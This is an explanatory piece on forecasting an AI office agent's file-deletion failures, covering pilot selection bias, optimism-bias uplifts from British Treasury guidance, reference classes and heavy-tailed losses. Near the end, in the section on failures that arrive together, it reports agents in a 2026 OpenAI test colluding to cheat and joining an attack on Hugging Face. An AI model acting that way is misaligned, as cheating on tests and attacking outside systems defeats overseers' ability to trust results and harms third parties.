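A pilot provides actual results, which a plan can't, but those results may be better than broad deployment would achieve. The people who run a pilot also choose where it takes place, and they often start where it is most likely to succeed.

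Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters from the company Opower that compared American households' energy use with their neighbours'. The data came from 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first 10 trials substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites, even though he adjusted for detailed household characteristics. Randomisation made each early estimate sound for its own site, but the early sites were not typical. Power companies in environmentally minded areas had signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also sent the first letters to heavy users, who had more to save.

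The office firm's first customers may differ in the same way. Suppose one office in five has a careful administrator and a tenth of the others' deletion rate. If only the careful offices volunteer, the rate at launch will be about eight times the pilot's. As with the shared folders, a bigger pilot with the same kind of volunteers would not help.

Selective publication can also inflate expectations. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials of nudges, such as reminders and reworded letters, with every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test such changes for government agencies. The nudge units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. The paper attributes about 70% of the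 gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. Most of the apparent decline therefore arose because the typical published effect was too large from the start, as small trials with disappointing results tended not to be published.

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn from Experiments?*, explain why effects shrink when governments expand a programme. Some of the original findings were false positives. The participants may have been unusually likely to benefit. The situation may also change. For example, a small programme can hire the best staff and supervise them closely, while a national one has to take whoever is available.

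It is easy to underestimate how many successful trials are false positives. Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas work, and a trial detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. On average, 8 working ideas and 4.5 useless ones pass, so 36% of the successes are false. When the organisers expand all the ideas that passed, the average effect falls by about a third, even if the participants and staff stay the same.

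In a safety trial, the corresponding mistake is passing a dangerous system. Staffing can also affect the result. If the office firm's own engineers sat with pilot users and restored lost files within minutes, the pilot is weak evidence about an office that has to wait two days for the support desk.

### Picking the cleanest of twenty trials

Choosing a system by its trial results can make it look safer than it is, even when every trial is fair and the firm hides nothing. Suppose a firm tests 20 systems for 1,000 sessions each, and every system fails on average once in 1,000 sessions. Each has a 37% chance of passing without a failure, so on average about seven will pass, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 10,000 (0.63^20). If the firm launches one that passed, that system will still fail at the same rate as the others, which is about 10,000 failures a month at 10 million sessions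 a month.

The 20 systems need not come from different companies. They could be versions of one agent with different instructions, or one agent that the firm adjusts and retests until a trial comes out clean. Either way, the rule of three is too generous to the winner, since it assumes that the firm would have reported this trial whatever the result. A simple correction divides the 5% risk of error by the number of versions tried. For k versions, the upper bound becomes −log(0.05/k)/n, using the natural logarithm:

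| Versions tried | Chance that at least one trial is clean | Upper bound for the chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3.0/n |
| 5 | 90% | 4.6/n |
| 10 | 99% | 5.3/n |
| 20 | 99.99% | 6.0/n |

The middle column covers trials of 1,000 sessions on systems that fail once in 1,000 sessions. The bound holds for any mixture of systems, and trying 20 versions only doubles it. That increase is modest, but the firm can account for it only if it has counted the versions it tried. A customer who hears about one clean pilot should ask how many pilots the firm ran.

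The firm can also run a new trial of the winner alone. Because the winner was chosen before this trial, the ordinary bound of 3/n applies to the new results. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 sessions still has a 37% chance of passing a second trial of 1,000 sessions, which is a reason to make the second trial much longer than the first.

The firm should still use the trials to choose a system. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that selecting on noisy forecasts beats random choice on average, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts. Suppose ten of the 20 systems fail once in 1,000 sessions and the other ten once in 10,000. A system picked at random from those with clean trials is one of the better ones about 71% of the time. Its expected failure rate is about 3.6 in 10,000, compared with 5.5 in 10,000 for a random pick from all 20. The trials improved the choice,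 but the chosen system's recorded failure rate of zero is still far below its real rate.

### Optimism about AI

The best-known measurement of misplaced optimism about AI concerns its benefits. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%, so doing the work had barely corrected their forecast. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

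The slowdown itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports results from a second METR trial, which began later in 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were therefore likely to be those where AI helped least, so here selection made the tools look worse. The original gap between forecast and result still holds for those programmers and tools, but applying it as a fixed discount to today's forecasts would be a mistake.

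It also doesn't show that developers underestimate how often their systems will do harm. A programmer who is wrong about saving time may still be right about the risk of losing files. The two judgments are connected only indirectly, because the benefit people expect affects how much harm they accept. If the office firm tolerates 10 deletions a month because it expects the agent to save its customers a quarter of their working time, and the agent saves them nothing, the firm has accepted the harm for a benefit that doesn't exist.

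For safety, there seems to be no public record like Flyvbjerg's that compares many developers' forecasts of failure rates with what happened after release. OpenAI's deployment simulations come closest, but they cover only one company, and their typical error measures the size of a miss and not its direction, so it can't show whether the forecasts were optimistic. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were more often too high than too low, but they came from a formula, so launch deadlines could not have biased them. How people use such figures afterwards is untested, including how many deletions they assume users will catch and which of several forecasts they show the person who approves the launch.

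## Adding an uplift for optimism

A planner can correct for optimism without knowing whether it comes from honest error, deception or selection. If similar projects have usually cost 50% more than their planners expected, adding 50% to the next estimate should improve it. For more than 20 years the British government has asked its planners to make such corrections, mostly to the estimated cost and duration of public projects. The office firm could adjust its forecast of unauthorised deletions in the same way.

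### The Treasury's table of uplifts

In 2002 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed large public projects in Britain and studied how far they had overrun, and why. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned the results into a table of uplifts for planners who have no better evidence. (HM Treasury is Britain's finance ministry, and the Green Book is its manual for judging spending proposals.)

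| Type of project | Uplift on capital cost, lower to upper | Uplift on duration, lower to upper |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development | 10% to 200% | 10% to 54% |
| Civil engineering, non-standard | 6% to 66% | 3% to 25% |
| Buildings, non-standard | 4% to 51% | 2% to 39% |
| Civil engineering, standard | 3% to 44% | 1% to 20% |
| Buildings, standard | 2% to 24% | 1% to 4% |

Outsourcing has a separate uplift of 0% to 41%, which applies to running costs.

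The upper figure is the average overrun, not a maximum. Mott MacDonald found it by comparing outcomes with estimates from the outline business case, the middle of three approval stages. The lower figure is the level to aim for by the time the government signs a contract, provided the planners have dealt with the usual causes of overruns.

A planner starts from the upper figure and works down. HM Treasury lists 21 causes, such as an inexperienced contractor or an unclear specification, and gives each one's share of the average overrun for each type of project. The planner gives every cause a mitigation factor between 0 (nothing done about it) and 1 (fully managed). With U for the upper figure, c for a cause's share and m for its mitigation factor,

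uplift = U × (1 − the sum of c × m over all causes)

Suppose a county council wants a version of the office agent built for its own records system, and its staff estimate a cost of £2 million and a duration of 10 months. Software development falls under equipment and development, so before any mitigation the council should plan for £6 million and 15.4 months. It then claims credit for four causes:

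| Cause | Share of cost overrun | Share of delay | Mitigation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 18% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Complex contract | 7% | 13% | 1 |
| Weak project management | 5% | none | 1 |
| Poor information about existing conditions | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Technology | 18% | 19% | 0 |
| Degree of innovation | 17% | 20% | 0 |
| All other causes | 31% | 24% | 0 |

The cost uplift falls by 9 + 7 + 5 + 4 = 25%, from 200% to 150%, which brings the cost estimate down to £5 million. The same steps reduce the duration uplift to about 39%, which gives an estimate of 13.9 months. The council must also add whatever it spent on managing the four causes to the cost estimate.

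The mitigation factors are judgments by people who may want the project to go ahead. The factor of 0.5 for the business case alone takes £360,000 off the estimate. If the council set every factor to 1, the formula would give an uplift of zero, below the 10% that HM Treasury treats as the target. HM Treasury therefore asks for tangible, independently verified evidence before any reduction.

Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend uplifts for benefits, or for running costs outside outsourcing. In those cases HM Treasury advises planners to calculate a switching value, the value at which a proposal stops being worthwhile, and to consider how likely that value is. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an invented proposal with an initial investment of £2 million remains worthwhile until the investment reaches £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%.

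### What the 2026 Green Book requires

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the current edition, requires planners to adjust for optimism from the start of an appraisal by raising costs and durations and lowering benefits. The size of the adjustment should be based on the average difference between the organisation's own past forecasts and outcomes. An organisation without such a record can use the older table of generic values in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), which now serves only as a fallback. As of January 2026, the web page with the table showed no update since 2013.

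The 200% for equipment and development is the least trustworthy number in the table. The Department for Transport had adopted it for IT projects, and De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) compared it with newer data for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. They found an average overrun of 69% at the earliest approval stage and wrote that the 200% "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)". The newer average is 50% for the outline stage, which is the stage the Treasury's table refers to. That would put the council's project at £3 million before mitigation instead of £6 million.

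### Reference class forecasting

A single average doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. Reference class forecasting keeps the whole range of past overruns and lets the decision-maker choose how much risk to accept. Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues, in *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England*, describe three steps for the government's housing agency:

1. Collect similar completed projects whose forecasts and outcomes are both known, preferably 20 to 30 or more.
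2. Calculate each overrun as actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus 1, and rank the results. With 25 projects, each one represents 4% of the class.
3. Decide on an acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, and read off the overrun that the same share of past projects exceeded. This is the uplift for the new estimate.

In one example, half of past projects overran by 60% or more and a fifth by 115% or more. A planner who accepts an even chance of an overrun adds 60% to the estimate, and one who accepts a 20% chance adds 115%. These uplifts apply only if the estimate does not already include an allowance for risk.

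*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), a guide written for the Department for Transport, brought the method into British transport planning. A motorway estimated at £100 million needed a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million to reduce the chance of an overrun to 20%. Flyvbjerg recommended the lower uplift only for investors who can tolerate overruns, or who fund many projects and can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another. A single project with no other source of money needs the higher uplift.

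Sixteen years later the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated the uplifts from far more cases, in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). All the figures below apply to estimates made at the final decision to build:

| Project type | Cases, 2004 | Uplift for a 50% / 20% chance of overrun, 2004 | Cases, 2020 | Uplift for a 50% / 20% chance of overrun, 2020 |
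|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |
| IT | none | none (10–200% from Mott MacDonald) | 5,303 | 0% / 50% |

For a £300 million metro line, using the larger class instead of the first 46 cases raises the budget with a 20% chance of overrun only slightly, from £471 million to £480 million. (Flyvbjerg's guide gives £504 million instead of £471 million, which does not match its own 57% uplift.) The budget with an even chance of overrun falls from £420 million to £357 million. In the larger class, the typical railway overruns by much less than the first 46 cases suggested, but the worst overruns are about as large.

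IT projects are the closest comparison to the office agent, and their cost overruns are very unevenly spread. About six in ten projects kept within their estimates, so an uplift set at the median adds nothing. But a fifth overran by 50% or more, and the average overrun was 42% even after the consultants excluded the highest and lowest 5% of cases. Bartlett and colleagues class 18% of IT-led projects as "black swans", with overruns far outside the normal range.

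Forecasts made earlier in a project need larger uplifts, but only at the top of the range. For rail, the uplift that leaves a 20% chance of overrun falls from 121% at the first approval stage to 77% at the second and 60% at the third, while the median is 19% at all three. For roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings and rolling stock, the 20% figure is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the second stage than at the third, and exactly 44 points higher again at the first. The consultants apparently estimated one adjustment for each stage and added it to every class. De Reyck and colleagues also doubted the constant median, because the median overrun in their data on British rail work changed significantly between early stages.

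### Have uplifts made forecasts more accurate?

The Department for Transport's 2020 update cites several studies that support the method. Across 420 building projects in Turkey, the method forecast costs more accurately than conventional methods, especially early on. Studies of nine and ten British offshore wind farms found that it made projects more likely to finish on time and within budget. The wind-farm result is weak evidence of accuracy, because any increase in a budget makes it easier to stay within.

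A fairer test is whether new projects exceed their uplifted budgets as often as they should. If planners accept a 20% chance of an overrun, about one project in five should overrun, and if none does, the uplifts are too high. This test doesn't work on the past projects used to set the uplift, because the planner chose it so that a fifth of them would exceed it. De Reyck and colleagues asked the consultants to compare predictions with outcomes since 2004, and to derive uplifts from one part of the data and check them on the rest. The researchers could not do this themselves because the data were confidential.

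In a note on research into rail costs, Britain's Department for Transport concluded that existing uplifts and contingencies had produced reasonably accurate estimates, with an average escalation of only 7%. Most of the projects studied were small maintenance and improvement jobs, with a median size of £650,000, so the result is weak evidence about new lines. On HS2, a high-speed railway, even the highest adjustments proved too low, according to a post on an LSE blog. One project can't refute a method that expects some overruns, but the largest overruns may exceed any uplift that planners consider.

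The rail study, also published by the Department for Transport, recommended using uplifts only in the early stages of a project, then replacing them with a quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the cost and probability of each identified risk. After Network Rail's planners had done these assessments, the median error was between 0% and −1%. The outside view is most useful when planners know little about the particular project.

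### Objections to uplifts

The most common complaint is that the past projects are too different from the new one. Flyvbjerg wanted a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and these aims conflict. British bridges and tunnels overran by 60% on average, compared with 28% for the whole international class. The consultants still recommended the international figures because the difference was not statistically significant. With only six British cases, the test could easily have missed a large real difference. De Reyck and colleagues make the same general point about small samples.

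The choice of class can also make one forecast too high and another too low. On average, British IT projects overran their budgets by 9%, compared with 42% internationally, and their schedules by 78%, compared with 28%. A British council that used the international class would probably set aside too much money and too little time, though the British schedule figure comes from only 36 projects.

Bartlett and colleagues reply that projects are rarely as unique as their teams believe, and that teams that consider their project unique tend to ignore useful experience. That is a good answer to a team that wants no uplift, but it does not help a team choose between two plausible classes. In that case, it is sensible to calculate both uplifts and see whether the decision changes. Flyvbjerg also conceded that placing a project within the range takes some intuition, which can reintroduce the optimism.

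A larger budget can also invite more spending. Flyvbjerg warned that uplifted budgets would be more than adequate for some projects, and that managers who saw the money as theirs would have less reason to control costs. He recommended that local authorities pay part of any overrun and that independent reviewers check the estimates. The 2026 Green Book goes further. Under its guidance, the organisation normally doesn't give the contingency to the project, and uses it only to estimate what reserves it may need. Similarly, if the office firm raises its forecast from 4 deletions a month to 11, it should staff the support desk for 11 but still hold the engineers to a limit of 4.

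The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected that such large uplifts distort comparisons between projects (TransportXtra, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*, 2017). They do if they don't reflect real overruns, but leaving them out also distorts comparisons when one type of project overruns more than another. Whether uplifts make comparisons more accurate therefore depends on how good the reference class is.

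### A worked uplift for failure rates

For an AI system, the equivalent of an overrun is the realised failure rate divided by the forecast rate. Suppose the office firm has ten earlier forecasts that it can compare with what happened after release. The ratios here are invented for illustration:

0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8, 5, 21

A ratio of 2 means that failures were twice as common as forecast. Suppose also that the firm has used some of the methods in earlier sections to forecast 4 deletions a month for the new agent, against its limit of 10:

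| Choice of uplift | Factor | Deletions a month after uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.45 | 5.8 |
| Mean without the largest ratio | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 80th percentile | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 14.8 |

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth ratios. The 80th percentile is the eighth, because eight of the ten ratios are no higher. The agent is within the limit at the median but exceeds it at the 80th percentile, so the firm needs to decide what risk it accepts before it looks at the table. The firm can also calculate a switching value, which is the ratio above which the agent would exceed the limit. Here it is 2.5, and three of the ten cases had a higher ratio.

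The mean suits a firm that launches many products and cares about the total number of failures. De Reyck and colleagues also prefer means to medians for economic appraisal. But one case accounts for more than half of this mean, and averages are unreliable when rare extremes dominate, as a later section explains.

Ten cases are also too few to determine the 80th percentile precisely. Common spreadsheet formulas that interpolate between cases would give 3.2 or 4.6 instead of 2.8. And if the new forecast is like the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of 11 positions: below the lowest past ratio, between any two neighbouring ones, or above the highest. Three of those positions are above 2.8, so the chance of exceeding it is 3 in 11, or 27%, rather than 20%. To keep the chance below 20%, the firm would have to use a factor of 5, and even a factor of 21 would leave a 9% chance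 of exceeding it. The firm would need 19 past cases for the chance of exceeding the highest ratio to fall to 5%.

The ten forecasts should come from the same method, the same stage of development and the same definition of failure as the new one. The firm should measure each outcome before it starts repairing faults, or quick repairs will make poor forecasts look good. It should not count ten behaviours from one release as ten cases, because a single flaw in the test environment could distort all of them. The firm should apply the uplift once, to the final forecast. If it also adds a margin to each assumption, such as the share of deletions that users will stop, it corrects for the same optimism twice.

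### Zeros, double counting and old models

The pilot had no deletions, so the forecast is zero, and multiplying it by 2.8 or 21 still gives zero. Some analysts replace the zero with a small number, such as half a deletion. That would give 500 deletions a month, or 1,400 after an uplift of 2.8, but both figures depend on the arbitrary choice of one half. Unless the firm has evidence for a forecast above zero, it should rely on the upper bound.

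Forecasts of zero also cause problems in the reference class. If the firm once forecast no failures and then had 50, the ratio has no finite value, and a spreadsheet may drop the case because of the division by zero, which would remove the worst miss from the class. The firm should rank such a case above all the others, which works for the median and the percentiles but not for the mean.

Applying an uplift to an upper bound counts sampling error twice. The pilot's bound of 3,000 deletions a month already allows for the chance that a small trial was lucky. Past ratios also vary partly because of luck, since some of the earlier forecasts came from small trials. Multiplying 3,000 by 2.8 gives 8,400, a figure with no clear meaning. Transport planners have to avoid a similar mistake. At the time of the 2021 review, the department's guidance added only 4% to the cost of conventional rail projects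 at the final stage, while the consultants' average was 30%. De Reyck and colleagues suggest that the department's uplift was lower because the department applied it, where possible, to an estimate that already included the expected cost of risks. Adding 30% to that estimate would count many of the same risks twice.

The firm should therefore uplift the forecast and report the bound beside it. To correct the bound for differences between trials and real use, it needs ratios from forecasts that were each based on many failures. With 100 failures, chance causes an error of only about 10%, so a large ratio must be due mostly to something else.

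A reference class drawn from older models may give an uplift that is too small or too large for a new one. The new agent may have tools that the earlier ones lacked, or behave differently because it recognises tests more often, but the firm may also have improved its forecasts since. Suppose the firm traced the ratio of 21 to a flaw in its simulation, as OpenAI did with its own 21-fold miss, and has fixed it. The team will want to remove that case, which would halve the mean but leave the 80th percentile at 2.8.

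There is a case for removing the uplift, since the repaired flaw should not cause another miss. But teams can usually explain a failure afterwards, and the next large miss may have a different cause that nobody has found yet. The Treasury's rule on mitigation is a reasonable way to settle this. Under it, the firm would keep the 21 until someone outside the team had shown that the repaired simulation, run on the older model, reproduced the failure rate already known from real use.

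It is unclear whether any AI developer or regulator applies an uplift like this to failure rates. The published steps of OpenAI's deployment simulation do not include one. British government departments may come closest to being required to apply one, because they must raise their estimates of social costs to correct for optimism, and the Green Book defines social costs broadly enough to include files that an AI system destroys. But the Treasury's fallback table has no row for such losses, so a department that wanted an uplift for them would have to start its own record of forecasts and outcomes.

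## When a few failures carry most of the harm

The uplifts in the last section change how many deletions the office firm expects. The harm also depends on how much each deletion destroys, which can vary far more than the number of deletions.

An average describes some quantities well and others badly. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, compare heights with town sizes. American men are about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme heights differ from the average by a factor of only about two. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but much of the population lives in cities hundreds of times that size. If losses from deletions vary as much as town sizes do, the firm could record many ordinary deletions and still know little about its expected losses.

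### The tail index

Suppose the cheapest deletion is a lost draft that costs $20. If the firm counts losses in units of $20, the minimum loss is 1. The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, in which

chance of a loss above x = x^(−α)

The tail index, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare if α is 3, but only about 13 times as rare if α is 1.1.

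To find how much of the expected harm comes from large losses, one multiplies each loss t by its probability density, α × t^(−α−1), and adds up everything above x:

∫ from x to ∞ of t × α × t^(−α−1) dt = α/(α − 1) × x^(1−α)

Setting x to 1 gives the mean loss, α/(α − 1). Dividing by this mean leaves

share of expected harm from losses above x = x^(1−α)

The formula requires α to be above 1. At 1 or below, the integral grows without limit and the mean is infinite.

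The chance of a loss above n^(1/α) is 1/n, so n failures include about one such loss on average. This makes n^(1/α) a fair guide to the largest loss the firm would see. For 1,000 failures:

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Typical largest loss | Share of expected harm beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 534 | 53% |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 203 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 100 | 10% |
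| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 32 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 1% |

At a tail index of 1.1, the median deletion costs $38 and the mean is $220. About 93% of deletions cost less than the mean. More than half of the expected harm comes from deletions so large that a sample of 1,000 failures would typically include none of them.

*What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) accounts for how the largest loss varies from one sample to another. By its formula, the share of harm from failures worse than the largest in a sample of 1,000 averages 51% at a tail index of 1.1 and 0.9% at 3. After n failures, the chance that the next will exceed the largest so far is about 1/n on average whatever the tail index, but the harm such a failure would do depends on the index.

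More data shrinks the hidden share quickly when the tail is thin, but hardly at all when it is heavy. To bring that share down to 10%, the firm would need a record of 32 failures if the tail index is 3, but 100 billion if it is 1.1.

### Why a sample average is usually too low

With a tail index of 1.1, the average loss in a sample of 1,000 deletions would typically be about $120, compared with the true mean of $220. About nine samples in ten would have an average below the true mean. The tenth would usually include a single deletion costing $90,000 or more, which would pull its average above the true mean, sometimes far above. Taleb's claim that the sample mean will "necessarily" underestimate the true mean in such cases is too strong, because the errors cancel out over many samples. But the firm has only one sample, and its average will probably be too low.

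Adding a 50% uplift based on typical cases raises $120 to $180, which is still too low. The firm would need to add 83%, but almost nothing if the tail index were 3. The typical deletion is similar in both cases, with a median loss of $38 in the first and $25 in the second, so the firm can learn little from it about which uplift to use. Past products may not help either, since their recorded average losses are probably too low for the same reason.

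The office firm has no sample of losses yet, and at the tolerable rate of 10 deletions a month, it would need more than eight years to record 1,000.

### A power law in IT overruns

Software projects show how heavy a tail can be in practice. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 projects from companies and American government agencies. For 4,677 of them, they could divide the actual cost by the estimated cost. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8. The worst case was a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost about $425,000, or 280 times as much. That project and the worst government project, which cost 240 times its estimate, account for about a seventh of the average overrun across all 4,677 projects.

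Above a ratio of 2, the overruns fitted a power law, as in a Pareto distribution. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an exponent of 2.3. Like Clauset and colleagues, they use the exponent of the probability density. That exponent is the tail index plus 1, so the tail index is 1.3. Mistaking 2.3 for the tail index would make the tail seem much thinner than it is.

With a tail index of 1.3, the largest overrun grows roughly as the number of projects to the power 0.77, so with ten times as many projects it would typically be about six times as large. If the office agent's losses followed the same tail, the largest loss among 10,000 deletions would be about 200 times the largest among 10.

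Small reference classes therefore tend to miss the worst cases. About 500 of the 4,677 projects cost more than twice their estimates, and on the fitted curve roughly 1 project in 75 costs more than ten times its estimate. A class of 20 projects would have about a 75% chance of including none of these tenfold overruns. Even a large class misses the worst cases if analysts exclude the most extreme ones before averaging, as the consultants who recalculated Britain's uplifts did.

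Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the average overrun "does not exist", because part of the upper tail is so heavy that its mean would be infinite. The evidence for this is weaker. They fitted the curve above different starting points, from a ratio of 1 to 45, and report a tail index below 1 for starting points between 7.1 and 18.8. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean only if it holds at the far end of the tail, so a heavy stretch in the middle does not show that the mean is infinite. However, their data may understate overruns, because only 29 of the 367 firms they approached took part, probably the better-run ones, and the data leave out cancelled projects.

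### Estimating a mean when harm has a limit

Real losses have an upper limit. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and the office agent cannot delete more than its customers have stored. A tail index below 1 can therefore describe the losses seen so far, but not losses of every size. Knowing the limit makes it possible to estimate a finite mean even when a fit to the data alone gives an infinite one.

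Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe a method for doing this. Let L be the smallest loss that counts, H the largest possible loss, and y a recorded loss. They replace each y with

z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

where the logarithm is natural. For losses far below H, z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z grows without limit, so an ordinary heavy-tailed curve can describe the z values. The analyst fits that curve, converts it back to the original scale and calculates the mean. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

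*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years, with each death toll scaled to today's world population. The tail index was about 0.6, which would imply an infinite mean if deaths had no upper limit. With a limit of 7.2 billion deaths, the estimated mean for conflicts above 145,000 deaths was 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. For other minimum sizes, the estimate was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the sample average.

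The limit does not have to be exact, because raising it by a quarter, to 9 billion, increased the estimated mean by only about a tenth. The estimate depends more on the fitted curve, and the figures for that are less reliable than they look. Putting Cirillo and Taleb's published parameters into their formula gives a mean of about 31 million instead of 36.9 million, which is still well above the sample average.

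For the office agent, suppose each of the 20,000 offices has an archive worth $200,000, which makes the limit $4 billion. If losses had a tail index of 0.8 up to that limit, the average deletion would cost about $4,500, but a sample of 1,000 deletions would typically average only about $600.

The firm should choose the limit according to whose harm it is measuring. Taleb and Cirillo note that a company's operating losses cannot exceed its capitalisation. The office firm's own losses would stop at bankruptcy, but its customers' losses would not, so a calculation using the firm's limit would leave out some of the worst outcomes.

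### How far to trust a fitted tail

These calculations rely on a tail index that few organisations can measure well. From the standard error that Clauset and colleagues give for the exponent, the uncertainty in a tail index is roughly

standard error = tail index / √n

where n is the number of losses in the tail. Suppose the firm has 25 such losses and estimates a tail index of 1.5. The standard error is 0.3, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. At 2.1, the mean loss is about twice the minimum. At 0.9, it is infinite. Even 100 losses would leave an interval of 1.2 to 1.8, in which the mean ranges from 6 times the minimum down to 2.3 times.

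The formula also assumes that the analyst knows where the tail begins. In the IT data, it gives a standard error of 0.06. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues also re-estimated the tail's starting point in each of 5,000 resamples, the standard error rose to 0.20, which is high for one of the largest collections of its kind.

Losses may not follow a Pareto curve. The usual alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws, and could rule out the log-normal for only one. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) compared the two distributions on the number of connections each point in a network has, and found that the log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases. That result is for networks rather than losses, and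 the 88% includes cases where the test could not tell the two apart. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on IT overruns and found that the power law fitted clearly better.

The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated size of the rarest losses. Suppose the firm knows that 1 deletion in 10 costs more than $160 and 1 in 100 costs more than $1,320. A Pareto curve with a tail index of 1.1 passes through both points, and so does a log-normal. The two curves almost agree on the losses in between. But 1 deletion in a million costs more than about $5.7 million on the Pareto curve and more than about $170,000 on the log-normal, a 33-fold difference.

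Statistical doubts about how heavy the tail is don't justify ignoring it when deciding whether to approve the launch. Under this log-normal, the most harmful 1 in 1,000 deletions still account for 14% of the expected harm, and the tail could be heavier than estimated.

More careful statistics cannot remove this uncertainty, because the data don't contain enough information about the worst failures. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) examines expected shortfall, the average loss within a chosen fraction of worst cases. For Pareto models with a finite mean, N observations are generally not enough to estimate it reliably for fractions much smaller than 1 in N. We therefore can't use a record of 1,000 deletions to reliably estimate the average harm from the worst one in a million.

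### Failures that arrive together

Every copy of the office agent runs the same model and so has the same faults. This means that deletions we have so far treated as separate events can share a cause. If a storage company changes how it labels shared folders, thousands of agents might misread the new labels on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Unlike the clustering of failures within a few pilot offices, it can affect every customer at once.

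Compare an agent that makes 100 independent deletions a month with one whose only fault causes 1,200 deletions in one month of the year:

| | Independent deletions | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average per month | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the monthly number | 10 | 332 |
| Deletions in the worst month of a typical year | about 116 | 1,200 |

Suppose the support desk can restore 120 deleted folders a month, and deleted folders stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. With independent deletions, the desk keeps up in almost every month and customers permanently lose very little. With the shared fault, the desk restores about 120 folders before the bin empties, and customers permanently lose about 1,080. The yearly number of deletions is the same in both cases, but the shared fault makes most of them permanent.

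A pilot is also much less likely to reveal a shared fault. If the fault appears in one month out of 12, a one-month pilot has an 11 in 12 chance of missing it, whether it includes 10,000 sessions or 10 million. The chance of catching it depends on how many months, software updates and outside changes the pilot covers. By the rule of three, the firm would need about three years without a shared fault to show with 95% confidence that one happens less than once a year.

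One fault can also spread through connected parts of a system. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme IT overruns arise this way. They simulated projects with 300 components, gave one component an overrun and assumed that it passed at full size to every component that depended on it. The total overruns followed a power law, although the initial overruns did not. This shows that dependence can produce a heavy tail, but they did not test the mechanism on real projects, so it may not explain the overruns in their data.

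AI agents can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a test (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 of them made contact and helped one another cheat, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A forecast that treated the agents' failures as independent would have put the chance of 700 joining the same attack at practically zero.

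### Capping the loss

When the firm cannot estimate the tail, it can still limit how much a failure can destroy. The table gives the average cost of a deletion under different caps, with every loss above the cap reduced to the cap:

| Tail index | No cap | $20,000 cap | $2,000 cap | $200 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite | $318 | $171 | $78 |
| 1.1 | $220 | $120 | $94 | $61 |
| 3 | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

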